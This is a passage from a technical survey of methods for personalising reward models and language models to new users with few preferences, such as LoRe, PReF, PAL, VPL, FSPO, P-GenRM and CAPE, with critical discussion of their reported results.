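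Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) found in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* that this made results vary widely with the random starting values. Their method, PReF, uses the same weighted sum as LoRe but allows negative weights. To find sensible starting values, they arranged the training choices in a table with a row for each user and a column for each pair of answers. A singular value decomposition breaks this table into patterns, each a list of user scores multiplied by a list of pair scores, and orders them by how much of the table they account for. The first few patterns supply the initial weights and components, which ordinary training then refines, with a penalty on large user weights. Removing either these starting values or the penalty made the results less stable.

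Fitting a new user's weights is much easier once the components are fixed, because the problem is then ordinary logistic regression with a single best solution. PReF also chooses which comparisons a new user sees, using a rule covered in the later discussion of questions.

The decomposition works only if many people have judged the same pairs, but PRISM's participants mostly judged answers to their own prompts. Shenfeld and colleagues therefore used language models to simulate users and generate 50 sets of preferences for each PRISM prompt. With 40 choices per new user, accuracy hardly improved beyond six components. This result can sometimes help in choosing how many components to try, but it describes the simulated users, not PRISM's participants.

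A test of PReF with 28 human volunteers used components learned from 84 simulated users, each with two traits, such as a preference for formal or for concise answers. Each volunteer compared two answers to each of 30 prompts. The first 15 choices set the volunteer's weights. For the other 15 prompts, one answer was GPT-4o's default and the other was adapted to those weights. Volunteers chose the adapted answer 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57.4% to 76.6%).

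This is encouraging, because real people made the choices and 15 is a realistic number. But the study doesn't separate personalisation from general improvement. If most of the volunteers wanted, say, more elaborate answers than GPT-4o gives by default, one adjustment for everybody would also have won. Showing each volunteer some answers adapted to another volunteer's weights would have distinguished the two.

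### Distance from an ideal answer

A weighted sum has trouble with tastes for a moderate amount of something. If a component measures length, a positive weight always favours the longer answer and a negative weight always favours the shorter one. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PAL*, use an older idea from psychology, in which each person has an ideal point and prefers whatever lies closer to it:

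$$r_u(x,y) = -\big\lVert f(x,y) - f(a_u) \big\rVert^2, \qquad a_u = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{u,k}\,p_k$$

Users share the function f, which places texts in a space where distance reflects how different the texts seem to people. They also share K prototype points p_k. A new user gets only K weights, which again can't be negative and must sum to 1. If length were all that mattered and the prototypes were 100 and 500 words, a user with weights of 0.75 and 0.25 would have an ideal of 0.75 × 100 + 0.25 × 500 = 200 words. That user would prefer whichever text was closer to 200 words, so 250 words over 400 and 150 over 50.

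Before a user has made any choices, the system can use the average weights of earlier users. Chen and colleagues compare this to what Netflix shows a new account. Their paper has a second version in which the ideal depends on the prompt. Bose and colleagues note that this version is mathematically a special case of LoRe's formula.

Chen and colleagues also worked out how the error for a new user depends on the amount of data, in a simplified case where f is linear. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the extra error compared with the best possible fit is at most about

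$$\sqrt{\frac{D^2 + DK^2}{N}} + \sqrt{\frac{K}{m}}$$

where D is the number of values that represent a text, N is the number of earlier users and m is the number of choices from the new user. Only the second term depends on the new user's choices, and it contains K instead of D. That is the mathematical case for sharing, since K might be 2 while D is in the thousands. The first term is the price. When D is 4,096, D² is about 17 million, far more than the number of users in any of these datasets. An upper bound like this can be very pessimistic, so it doesn't mean that a developer needs 17 million users. It does mean that the new user's choices can't make up for badly learned shared parts, however many there are.

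PAL's main language test used TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts for which annotators chose between two summaries. Chen and colleagues used a version in which the choices depend on length, with a majority preferring long summaries and a minority preferring short ones. Given ten choices from each new user, PAL predicted 91.6% of their other choices, compared with 55.4% for ordinary DPO. These users are practically the two-group population again, so two prototypes fit them by construction. The real choices in the image experiments seemed much more uniform, and the researchers say PAL could beat the previous best there with a single prototype. They attribute this uniformity to the strict rubrics that annotators often have to follow.

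### When even a few weights are too many

If a new user picks the first of the two earlier answers, which score (1.0, 0.2) and (0.3, 1.0), the weights that make this choice most likely are 1 for concision and 0 for depth. These weights ignore depth entirely, although a user who values concision only slightly more than depth could make the same choice. More choices correct the error, but a cold-start system has to answer before it has them.

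PReF's penalty holds the weights back by pulling them towards zero, where the model predicts a coin toss for every pair. It would be better to hold them near the weights of a typical user. Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapts to Any*, do this in a method called Meta Reward Modeling, which learns the starting weights. Training rehearses the arrival of a new user over and over. The method takes a training user, sets aside a tenth of their comparisons, and moves the weights one small step from the shared start w_0:

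$$\mathbf{w}_u = \mathbf{w}_0 - \alpha\,\nabla L_u(\mathbf{w}_0)$$

L_u is the user's loss on that tenth and α is the step size. The method then measures how well w_u predicts the remaining nine tenths, and adjusts w_0 and the component rewards to improve that prediction. Training therefore optimises for accuracy after the step, which is what a real new user needs. Cai and colleagues used only two components and found no clear gain from adding more.

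They also gave more influence to users whom the model still predicted badly after the step. A user whose loss L is above a threshold τ, set to separate the harder half of the users in each training batch, counts for more according to

$$\sigma\left(\frac{L-\tau}{0.5}\right)$$

A user 0.5 above the threshold gets a weight of 0.73, and one 0.5 below it gets 0.27. On PRISM, removing this weighting of users lowered accuracy for new users from 64.9% to 64.5%, while removing the learned start lowered it to 63.1%.

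Among the worst-predicted tenth of new users, accuracy was 37.9% with the full method and 37.2% without the extra emphasis on hard-to-predict users, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. Chance probably explains much of why both figures are so low. If every user had a true accuracy of 65% and 15 test comparisons, the lowest-scoring tenth would still average only about 43%. It is also difficult to distinguish users with unusual taste from users who choose inconsistently, and extra emphasis on inconsistent users trains the model to fit noise.

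Another option is to keep track of how uncertain the weights are. Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, criticise LoRe and PReF for reducing each user to a single point, as if the system knew everyone equally well. In their method, a network turns each of the user's comparisons into a rough guess about the user's position in a space of preferences, with a variance v_i that expresses how vague the guess is. The combined estimate is an average that gives precise guesses more influence, and its variance v_u follows from

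$$\frac{1}{v_u} = \sum_i \frac{1}{v_i}$$

Two guesses with variances of 1 and 4 combine into one estimate with a variance of 0.8. The user's weights then depend on the distance from this estimate to a set of shared reference points, each with its own variance. Computing weights for a new user takes one pass through the network, without any fitting. Lee and colleagues report higher accuracy than LoRe, PReF and PAL on three datasets, including PRISM.

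The formula's combined variance doesn't reflect changes in a user's taste, because it depends only on how uncertain each guess is, not on whether the guesses agree. If the individual guesses are equally precise, a user whose ten recent choices contradict ten older ones gets the same variance as a user who made twenty consistent choices. The estimate for the first user falls halfway between the old taste and the new one.

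### Using answers that nobody has judged

Because user choices are scarce but answers are easy to generate, *PerSPL* (Xu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) keeps LoRe's components and weights and adds a large pool of answers with no user or label attached. After a first round of ordinary training, the model predicts which of these answers each user would like, then retrains on its confident predictions alongside the real choices. It repeats these two steps several times.

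Judging a lone answer is difficult because the Bradley-Terry formula fixes only the differences between scores. A model might score the chosen and rejected answers to one prompt at 101 and 100, and those to another prompt at 1 and 0. Both predictions are right, yet the rejected answer to the first prompt scores far above the chosen answer to the second, so no single threshold can separate liked answers from disliked ones. PerSPL adds a penalty that pushes the average score of each pair towards zero:

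$$\left(\frac{r(x,y_c)+r(x,y_r)}{2}\right)^2$$

Both pairs then become 0.5 and −0.5, which puts the scores on a common scale. For each user, the method fits a rising curve that converts a score into the probability that the user would have chosen an answer with that score. It labels an answer as liked or disliked only when this probability is far enough from one half.

The centring is essential when the method uses unjudged answers. On TL;DR with 150 choices per training user, adding these answers without centring cut accuracy for new users from 69.6% to 62.5%. With centring, accuracy was 70.3% whether or not the method used them. Across four settings on two datasets, unjudged answers raised accuracy for new users by at most 0.6 percentage points once the scores were centred.

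Gains this small make sense, because the pool contains no information about the user. The method still has to predict which of the pool's answers this person would like from the same few choices. The extra answers can still make training less sensitive to errors in those choices. When Xu and colleagues flipped a fifth of the labels for simulated users, the pool added 3.2 points, but only 0.7 when all its answers came from language models absent from the labelled data.

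### Reported results

The table gives one main result for new users from each paper, with the pooled model or default answer it competed against.

| Method | Shared by all users | Fitted for each user | Choices per new user | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRe | Component rewards | Weights that sum to 1 | 9 | 93.3% accuracy against 86.4% pooled, PersonalLLM |
| PReF | Component rewards | Weights of either sign | 15 | 67% win rate over GPT-4o's defaults, 28 volunteers |
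| PAL | Distance function and prototypes | Weights that sum to 1 | 10 | 91.6% accuracy against 55.4% for DPO, TL;DR with length groups |
| Meta Reward Modeling | Two component rewards and starting weights | Two weights | 50 | 69.0% accuracy against 67.8% pooled, TL;DR |
| PerSPL | Component rewards | Weights that sum to 1 | 12 | 81.0% accuracy against 78.1% pooled, Chatbot Arena |

The large gains in accuracy come from artificial preferences, while gains on real people's choices are between one and three points. Bose and colleagues reported a larger gain for LoRe on PRISM, with 71.0% for new users against 61.0% for the pooled model. However, Eldagla and colleagues could not reproduce LoRe's published accuracies, and Bose and colleagues told them that a bug in the released data preparation had affected those figures. When Cai and colleagues ran LoRe on PRISM, it scored 63.0% over all users,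 below the pooled model's 64.4%. LoRe's advantage on PersonalLLM's simulated users seems real, since Xu and colleagues also found it, at 94.0% against 89.0% in the setting where users differ least.

Gains of a point or two are also hard to interpret because the pooled model's accuracy varies so much between papers. On TL;DR with 100 choices per training user, its accuracy for new users was 60.0% in Bose and colleagues' experiments, 64.3% in Xu and colleagues' and 67.8% in Cai and colleagues'. Some of these baselines were evidently weak. On HelpSteer2, where simulated users weigh up human ratings of each answer, Xu and colleagues' pooled model scored 63.2%. The ready-made reward model that supplied its text representation scored 67.4% with no further training.

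A method can also improve accuracy without personalising anything. On Community Alignment, Eldagla and colleagues' model was 3.0 points more accurate than the reward model it started from. Removing every personal correction changed that by less than 0.1 points, so almost all of the improvement came from a better shared reward. LoRe, fitted to the same data with several components, memorised users' choices without learning their general preferences. It predicted 99.5% of its training comparisons but only about 61% of new ones.

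### Simulated users who fit the formula by design

*PersonalLLM* (Zollo, Siah and colleagues, 2025) is the source of LoRe's best result. It collected 10,402 open-ended prompts, obtained answers to each from eight language models, and scored every answer with ten published reward models. A simulated user is a random set of ten weights that sum to 1. The user's reward for an answer is the weighted sum of the ten scores, which is LoRe's formula with ten components.

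LoRe's success on these users is therefore partly built into the test, because every simulated user's taste is a mixture of reward models, as LoRe assumes. In the most diverse setting, nearly every user is a close copy of one of the ten reward models, so the nine choices only have to identify which one. Bose and colleagues also made the choices easy to learn from by pairing the user's favourite of the eight answers with their least favourite, and the user always chose the favourite.

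The result is still informative, because the method had to discover the components from choices alone, and PAL did no better than the pooled model in the most diverse setting of the same experiment. PersonalLLM's users also disagree more than the usual alternative, in which a language model is prompted to answer as a person of a certain age or profession. The most popular answer won a majority of users for only about half of the prompts, compared with nearly 90% for such personas. Zollo and colleagues don't claim that their users are realistic, and they compare the benchmark to an artificial image-recognition task that still led to useful methods. The benchmark can show that a method finds shared components when they exist, but not whether real tastes have such components. HelpSteer2's simulated users and PReF's 84 can't show this either, since simple recipes generated them too.

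### Tastes outside the mixture

LoRe can fail when a user doesn't fit the mixture. Suppose a user likes concision, dislikes depth, and has to choose between answers that score (1.0, 0.2) and (0.9, 0.0) on those two components. LoRe's weights can't be negative, so every mixture favours the first answer, which scores higher on both. The user prefers the second, and LoRe can't learn to predict that, however many choices the user makes. Eldagla and colleagues showed this with synthetic users who had opposite tastes. With one component, LoRe predicted 51% of choices, while a version that allowed negative weights predicted 89%. With two components, LoRe caught up, because one could point the opposite way from the other.

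Negative weights don't help if no component measures what a user cares about. A user might care mainly about humour, for example, while the model measures only concision and depth. When two answers have the same scores on both, the model gives each a 50% chance of being chosen, however often the user picks the funnier one. In the model's output, this user is hard to tell apart from one who chooses at random. The fit still produces a set of weights, with no warning that they describe the user badly.

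Components can also rank answers so similarly that changing their weights barely changes the result. Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax*, examined reward models with several components and a small network, called a router, that sets the components' weights for each prompt. Ordinary training gave the components almost equal weights on every prompt and left their scores strongly correlated. The researchers added penalties that favoured a few active components per prompt and discouraged correlated scores. Adapting the router to new preferences with 50 examples then raised accuracy by 25.8 points, compared with 9.6 points for the ordinary version. However, the penalties lowered general accuracy by two to three points in a test on Reddit users' preferences.

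A mixture also limits which changes in a user's preferences the system can follow. If someone moves from wanting depth to wanting concision, the components still apply and only a few weights need refitting, which takes little enough computation to do every evening. The methods here don't adjust to such changes on their own. LoRe and PReF count a user's old and new choices equally, and Cai and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes preferences stay fixed while it adapts. But refitting the weights cannot capture a taste that was absent from the training population. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that PAL fails for new users who fall outside its prototypes. They propose learning new prototypes as such users arrive, but leave this for future work.

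## Inferring preferences from a user's examples or a written profile

Even a method with only two weights per user has to fit them for each new user. Another family of methods does all the fitting during training. Developers train one network on many people's choices, and the network then takes a new user's examples as input and adjusts its scores to match. This should also suit changing preferences, since replacing old examples with new ones changes the scores immediately, but the system still has to work out which examples are out of date.

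### Turning choices into a vector

The idea goes back to Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*. Their method (VPL for short) has an encoder that condenses a few comparisons into a vector, a short list of numbers that stands for the user. A language model first converts each prompt and answer into numbers. A small network combines the numbers for the two answers in each comparison, and a further layer merges the comparisons. The result is a mean μ and a spread s for each coordinate of the vector. During training, the system then draws the user's vector z at random:

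$$z = \mu + s\,\varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0,1)$$

The reward model takes z as an extra input alongside the prompt and answer. Training makes the following quantity as large as possible for each user u, whose comparisons are D_u:

$$\mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c,z)-r(x,y_r,z)\big)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z \mid D_u)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0,1)\big)$$

The first part is the usual Bradley-Terry fit, but with a personal reward. The second penalises the user's distribution q for differing from a standard normal distribution. For each coordinate, the penalty is β times ½(μ² + s² − 1 − ln s²), where μ and s are the mean and standard deviation of q in that coordinate.

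Without the noise term ε, the encoder could give every training user a slightly different vector, and the reward model could memorise each user's choices. With the noise, z varies each time, so the reward model has to give sensible scores for a range of nearby vectors. Users with similar vectors then get similar rewards, and a new user whose vector falls between those of two training users gets rewards between theirs. The penalty discourages the encoder from reducing the noise by shrinking the spread, s. If μ is 0, cutting s from 1 to 0.1 raises the penalty from 0 to 1.8, which is worthwhile only if the more precise vector improves the predictions enough to offset the increase. The noise doesn't serve this purpose after training, and the implementation in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) sets the spread to zero for evaluation so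 that the same choices always produce the same scores.

Poddar and colleagues tested VPL on simulated users built from UltraFeedback, a dataset of answers with separate ratings for qualities such as helpfulness and honesty. One type of user always picked the more helpful answer and the other the more honest one. The researchers kept only the pairs on which the two types disagreed, so a pooled model would get about half of them wrong. Given a few choices from each user, their smaller VPL model correctly predicted 74.8% of the user's other choices, against 49.8% for the pooled model. With four types of user, the figures were 61.5% and 53.5%. When the researchers flipped half of the labels in the examples, which made the examples uninformative, VPL did no better than the pooled model, so the encoder was using the choices. But the examples came from a small fixed set, and a real user's everyday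 choices would be less familiar to the encoder.

Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that VPL's vector can end up the same for everyone. The penalty is zero when every user has a mean of 0 and a spread of 1. The reward model can already predict many choices from the answers alone, so while the vectors are still unreliable, training can easily improve the objective by ignoring them. The result is a pooled reward model with an unused input. To detect this collapse, Kim and Kim paired each user with an imaginary one who makes the opposite choices. A working encoder gave the two users opposite means, while a collapsed one gave them the same mean.

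With four types of simulated user, VPL collapsed at every penalty strength Kim and Kim tried, and its accuracy of about 57% matched the pooled model's. Their remedy, which mainly involved training the encoder to give opposite preferences mirror-image vectors, raised accuracy to about 62%. But avoiding collapse doesn't guarantee personalisation. In one experiment with two types of user, 88% of the vector's coordinates still varied between users, yet VPL's accuracy was 62.4% and the pooled model's was 62.3%.

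### Putting the examples in the prompt

A language model can also take the user's comparisons as text in its prompt, which adapts the model without changing its weights. This is called in-context learning, and *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) describes it as a widely adopted way to personalise reward models. The paper favours further training on the user's examples, but acknowledges that updating weights usually takes a lot of compute when preferences change often and can overfit the model to a few choices.

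Ordinary language models have had no training in guessing people's tastes from their choices. Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *FSPO*, short for few-shot preference optimisation, supply that training by treating each user as a small learning task. Each training step picks a user, puts a few of their comparisons in the prompt and holds back another. The model then has to favour the answer that the user chose in the held-back comparison. This is the same rehearsal of a new user's arrival as in Meta Reward Modeling, except that the adaptation happens in the prompt instead of through a step on the weights. The loss is

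$$\mathcal{L} = \Big(h - \frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2$$

where h is the difference between the two log-ratios in the DPO loss, computed with the user's examples in the prompt. DPO always rewards a wider gap, while this loss aims for a fixed one. As with DPO, the reward is implicit in the language model, so the trained model can write the personalised answer itself.

Singh and colleagues point out that N choices between two answers can distinguish at most 2^N kinds of user. Four choices can distinguish up to 16 kinds, and eight up to 256. The number is lower if the choices are noisy or test the same taste twice.

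Training needs many users with several choices each, so the researchers generated artificial users. Their main set has 1,500 personas, which began as combinations of age, gender and location. To get answers that people might disagree about, they had a model list different viewpoints on a question and then write an answer from each. Short personas don't settle most choices. For example, a persona with no stated diet might prefer vegan cake recipes in one comparison and a steakhouse in the next. Whenever the description left a choice open, the labelling model picked at random and added a reason to the persona, so that later choices would agree. This step took repeated labels for the same comparison from about as mixed as a 66–34 split to about as mixed as 97–3. It makes the artificial users easier to learn from, but also more consistent than real people.

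In a variant of FSPO, the model first writes a description of the user from the examples, then uses it when answering. Synthetic users have known personas, so the researchers could train this step by rewarding descriptions closer to the true persona. A language model judging on behalf of the synthetic users preferred FSPO's answers to the original model's 82.6% of the time, and 90.3% with the description step. The original model reached 90.9% when given the true persona, so the written description captured nearly all the information about the user that affected the judge's choices.

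Singh and colleagues then recruited 50 people, who labelled some comparisons and judged answers to 11 other questions. They preferred FSPO's answers to the original model's 68% of the time, and to those of a model fine-tuned on varied viewpoints 72% of the time, so training on synthetic users does carry over to real ones. As in PReF's study, though, it isn't clear how much of the gain comes from personalisation, because the 50 people never compared FSPO with a model trained with the same kind of loss but without the few-shot examples. On the synthetic users, that model already beat the original 72.4% of the time.

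### Users unlike anyone in training

FSPO's personas can't cover every taste, so a new user may differ from everyone in training. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (Sun, Xu and Wei, 2026) analyses this case using a simplified single-layer transformer. For each quality of an answer, the model averages how consistently the user picked the answer with more of it, then multiplies the averages by a fixed matrix to estimate how much the user values each quality. But the averages level off as preferences get stronger, because a user can't pick an answer more than 100% of the time.

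Suppose a user has a weight of 4 for concision and 1 for depth, and each example varies one quality by one unit. The user picks the more concise answer 98% of the time and the deeper one 73% of the time. Subtracting losses from wins gives averages of 0.96 and 0.46. If the training users all had weights near 1, the model learned to multiply these averages by about 2.16, so it estimates weights of 2.1 and 1. Suppose the user then compares two answers, and the first is 1 unit better on concision but 3 units worse on depth. The user prefers the first, since 4 − 3 = 1, but the model calculates 2.1 − 3 = −0.9 and predicts the second.

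Sun and colleagues' proof covers only the simplified model, and the limit it finds comes from that model's fixed matrix, not from the choices. The Bradley-Terry formula converts 98% and 73% back into gaps of 4 and 1, and ordinary logistic regression would find the weights given enough varied choices. The proof therefore doesn't support their conclusion that adapting to unseen users from choices alone is "fundamentally impossible", even for expressive transformers. Adapting to unseen users is still a problem in practice. GPT-2, a small transformer without the simplified model's restriction, predicted 92.5% of choices by synthetic users of a familiar kind but only 69.4% by users of an unfamiliar kind.

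Their remedy is to record how long each choice took, since people tend to decide faster when they have a strong preference. In the model of decision-making that they assume,

$$r(A)-r(B) = \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{\text{average choice}}{\text{average time}}$$

where a choice counts as +1 for A and −1 for B. This ratio doesn't level off. With response times, GPT-2's accuracy on the unfamiliar synthetic users rose to 87.5%. In data from 42 people choosing between pairs of foods, accuracy for an unseen group rose from 63.1% to 70.5% when the model had 16 examples, but only from 58.1% to 60.5% with four.

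Response times are poorly suited to the cold-start problem. The method's guarantee depends on averaging over many people with identical tastes, but a single new user provides only one response time per choice. Comparing two long answers also takes a while even when the preference is strong, and Sun and colleagues acknowledge that response times may be hard to measure reliably in practice.

### Writing the criteria before the score

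VPL gives scores without explanations. *P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) introduces a reward model that writes out its reasons before scoring. For each request, the model describes the user in that situation, lists weighted criteria and judges each answer against them. Because the criteria are new each time, the same person can get brief answers while driving and expressive ones in casual conversation. The model is therefore estimating intent as well as lasting preference.

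Training has three stages:

1. OpenAI's o3 writes example evaluations from users' past choices and stated criteria, and P-GenRM learns to imitate the ones that pass a filter.
2. Reinforcement learning trains P-GenRM to manage without the stated criteria. It gets 1 point for scoring the chosen answer higher, plus up to half a point from a judge model for covering the criteria that the user had stated.
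3. Training continues on a growing share of difficult comparisons, with no points for the reasoning.

All three stages contributed to accuracy on PRISM, which rose from 57.1% after the first stage to 63.8% after the second and 65.3% after the third. Plausible criteria alone were not enough, since the second stage reached only 60.9% without the points for correct scores.

For users with little history, P-GenRM borrows from similar people. The researchers converted the written preferences into vectors, grouped them into 50 clusters and adjusted each cluster's centre, or prototype, until it helped to predict its members' choices. The system assigns a new user to the nearest prototype and finds the most similar users there. It then writes m scoring schemes from the user's own history and n from the similar users' histories, and combines them:

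$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \text{own}_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \text{similar}_j$$

| Schemes used | Accuracy on PRISM |
|---|---|
| 1 own | 65.3% |
| 16 own | 66.7% |
| 32 own | 67.7% |
| 16 own, 8 similar | 68.1% |
| 16 own, 16 similar | 64.6% |
| 8 similar | 57.7% |

Averaging several schemes, each a separate attempt at the same user's criteria, clearly helps. The evidence for adding similar users' schemes is weaker. Combining 16 of the user's own schemes with those of eight similar users scored 0.4 points higher than using 32 of the user's own, and needed fewer schemes, but the difference was smaller than the standard error of either score. Adding 16 similar users did worse than using one of the user's own schemes. The formula gives the user's average and the similar users' average equal weight, however many schemes each contains, so the similar users' average counts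 as much as the user's own even when the group expands to include less similar people.

P-GenRM with a single scheme scored 2.1 points higher on PRISM and 5.5 points higher on Chatbot Arena than a pooled model trained on the same population. In the same tests, VPL scored 58.3% on PRISM, five points below the pooled model, so its success on simulated users did not carry over to PRISM.

Zhang and colleagues also tested unseen users with short histories, using questions from LaMP-QA. Six language models wrote answers, and three stronger models ranked them by the points that each asker wanted covered. P-GenRM's ranking had an average correlation of 0.638 with the stronger models' ranking, compared with 0.524 for the untrained model of the same size and 0.619 for Qwen3-235B, a model about thirty times larger. These results are weak evidence for a cold-start advantage. No people judged the answers,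 and every correlation reported for a subject is a value that comparing just two rankings of six items can produce, which suggests that each one compares two overall rankings and is not an average over users. If so, P-GenRM beat Qwen3-235B by the smallest possible step in two subjects and lost by the same step in the third.

P-GenRM also gives recent choices no priority. When a history is too long, the system picks items from it at random.

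### Profiles that the system keeps and updates

An assistant can keep a written profile of the user and revise it during the conversation, instead of inferring everything again for each request. *Teaching Language Models to Evolve with Users* (Zhao, Sui and colleagues, 2025) trains a small language model to do this by having it talk to simulated users. GPT-4o-mini plays each user and gradually reveals that user's hidden profile. At every turn, the model being trained writes an answer and its current version of the profile. The method, RLPA, rewards the two separately.

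The profile reward compares the model's profile with the hidden one:

$$R_{\text{profile}} = \frac{2 \times \text{correct entries}}{\text{entries written} + \text{entries in the true profile}}$$

If the true profile has ten entries and the model writes six, four of them correct, it receives a reward of 0.5. Adding ten guesses, only one of them correct, would lower the reward to 0.38, which discourages padding the profile. For the response reward, GPT-4o-mini checks that the answer fits the model's own version of the profile and that it is natural, relevant, logical, engaging and informative. If the answer fails any of these checks, this reward is zero.

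Because the response reward uses the inferred profile, an answer can score well by fitting a mistaken profile. The profile reward corrects for that. With both rewards, answers to new simulated users averaged 73.4 out of 100 for alignment, compared with 66.2 with only the response reward and 45.5 with only the profile reward. Learning to infer a user's preferences was therefore not enough to teach the model to use them in its answers.

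In a longer test with a fixed user, the profile's accuracy rose from 9.3 at the first turn to 52.5 at the fiftieth, close to the maximum the user's messages allowed, and was 49.1 at the seventieth. Zhao and colleagues also changed some users' profiles at the sixth turn of a conversation. RLPA scored 70.3 at that turn and 82.4 by the ninth, while a model trained with DPO fell from 71.6 to 25.7. These results are promising for tracking change, but GPT-4o-mini both played the users and judged the answers during training. The model may have learned how GPT-4o-mini hints at a preference, and people may hint differently or not at all.

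A profile that the system keeps rewriting should also be a good basis for the next version. Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Text as a Universal Interface for Transferable Personalization*, trained a model that takes the old summary and the latest interactions and writes a new summary. Its reward is the probability that another language model, given the summary, assigns to the user's actual next choice. An early summary also earns credit for the versions that grow out of it:

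$$R(\text{early}) = r(\text{early}) + \gamma \times \text{average } r(\text{later versions})$$

With γ at 0.5, for example, a summary that scores 0.80 now but leads to later versions scoring 0.60 gets a combined score of 1.10. A summary that scores 0.75 both times gets 1.125, so training favours it. Across nine benchmarks, the 8-billion-parameter model averaged 75.1%, 4.2 points above an open 20-billion-parameter model from OpenAI. Its summaries also improved other language models' results by 0.8 to 8.7 points, depending on the model and task.

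### Vectors and text compared

Liu and colleagues argue for text because people can read and edit it and any language model can use it. Users can't tell from VPL's vector whether it encodes a preference for long answers. To correct the vector, they have to make more choices or get old ones removed, and neither is guaranteed to change it in the right way. With a text profile, they can delete a mistaken line, although it may come back if the system later rewrites the profile from the same history.

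Memory features in commercial assistants have relied on this advantage. By the end of 2025, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini could all carry information about a user between conversations and let users view and delete at least some of it as text. ChatGPT could also draw on past conversations that did not appear in its list of saved memories, so correcting the list did not necessarily correct everything it used.

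Text is also much easier to move between models. A vector is useless to a reward model that wasn't trained with it, so changing the model may mean encoding every user again. A written profile can go straight into another model's prompt, as can the raw comparisons that FSPO uses. But this portability increases the risk to privacy. Zhao and colleagues warn that profiling can infer health conditions or political views without the user's consent, and a written guess of this kind is easy to copy and understand.

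A written profile most easily loses the strength of a preference. "Prefers concise answers" could describe someone who picks the shorter answer 60% of the time or 95% of the time, and it can make a guess based on three choices look like a fact. A vector can represent small differences in strength, and VPL's spread can show that there is little evidence. But a vector has no obvious way to represent reasons or exceptions, such as wanting short answers except about medicine, unless the model happened to learn one in training. Even when a profile includes such details, adding it to a reward model's input can lower accuracy, as the Personalized RewardBench results showed for users' raw histories.

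Written summaries and VPL's vector also lose the evidence behind them. If a summary drops a remark that seemed trivial in March, and the system keeps only the summary, it can't recover the remark when it turns out to matter in June. VPL's vector doesn't record which choices it came from or when the user made them.

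## Choosing which questions to ask a new user

The methods described so far use whatever examples a new user supplies, but a system can also ask questions. The user has a hidden profile of what they want from an answer to the task at hand. The system starts with a belief about that profile based on data from other people, then asks questions one at a time, updating the belief after each reply, until it reaches its question limit. It then predicts the whole profile, including the parts it never asked about, and writes an answer to match.

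### Telling a model to ask is not enough

In *PrefDisco*, Li, Bose and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models can choose which questions to ask a new user when a prompt simply tells them to. They took problems from ten existing benchmarks, in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and social reasoning, and paired each problem with simulated users who cared about a few qualities of the answer, such as the amount of jargon. Each of 21 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic answered under three conditions: with no information about the user, after asking up to five questions, and with the user's full profile in the prompt. A judge model scored how well the answers suited the user.

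In 61 of the 210 combinations of model and benchmark (29%), answers suited users worse after the model asked questions than when it had no information about them. Each result is an average over many conversations, so the share of individual conversations that went badly may differ from 29%. The share of combinations also depends on the set-up, since an earlier workshop version of *PrefDisco* with 22 models reported 42.6%. All the models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better.

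The models asked only 1.48 questions on average. Those that asked more tended to do better, but forcing them to ask more, by fixing the number of questions, made answers suit users better on social reasoning and worse on mathematics and science. Personalisation also made the models less accurate. They solved 65.2% of problems with no information about the user, 61.8% with the full profile and 60.1% after asking questions. Two thirds of that drop occurred when the models had the full profile and asked nothing, so it came mostly from trying to follow the user's preferences.

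### Uncertain answers and informative answers

A system that calculates which questions to ask needs a rule for comparing them. Suppose 60% of users like brief answers and 40% like long ones. Question A asks the user to pick between a brief and a long answer. Question B is a yes-or-no question about something else, which both groups answer in nearly the same way. For a question with two possible replies, entropy measures how uncertain the reply is, from 0 bits when it is certain to 1 bit when both replies are equally likely.

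| | Question A | Question B |
|---|---|---|
| "Brief" or "yes" among the 60% | 90% | 60% |
| "Brief" or "yes" among the 40% | 10% | 50% |
| "Brief" or "yes" overall | 58% | 56% |
| Entropy of the reply | 0.981 bits | 0.990 bits |
| Average entropy if the group were known | 0.469 bits | 0.983 bits |
| Information about the group | 0.51 bits | 0.007 bits |

Uncertainty sampling selects the question whose reply is hardest to predict, which is B by a small margin. But B's reply would be almost as hard to predict if the system already knew the user's group, so it reveals almost nothing about the group. Information gain subtracts the entropy that would remain if the group were known, and so selects A. The reply to A moves the probability that the user likes long answers from 40% to either 86% or 7%. The reply to B moves it to 45% or 36%, and the system would keep giving brief answers either way.

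### CAPE

Bose and colleagues used these ideas to build CAPE, a questioning system described in *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (earlier versions of the paper call it PEP). CAPE describes each task by 15 criteria, such as humour, formal definitions or worked examples. A user's profile records the level they want on each, from 1 to 5, or that they have no preference.

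The first stage takes place before the new user arrives. CAPE learns from the complete profiles of other users which preferences go together. In the version that worked best, it fits one linear regression per criterion:

$$v_c = \boldsymbol{\beta}_c \cdot \mathbf{z} + \text{noise}$$

Here v_c is the level a user wants on criterion c, and z records which of the other 14 criteria the user has answered questions about and their answers. Each regression has 29 weights, and the regressions for all the criteria in the experiment have about 12,000 in total, compared with 8 billion in each of the language models used as baselines.

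The second stage updates the system's estimate of the new user's preferences. An alternative version of CAPE sorts people into types and uses Bayes' rule to revise the probability of each type, the same calculation that raised 40% to 86% above. The regression version adds the reply to z, which shifts the predictions for all the other criteria.

To choose a question by information gain, the regression version estimates how much each possible question would reduce its uncertainty about everything else:

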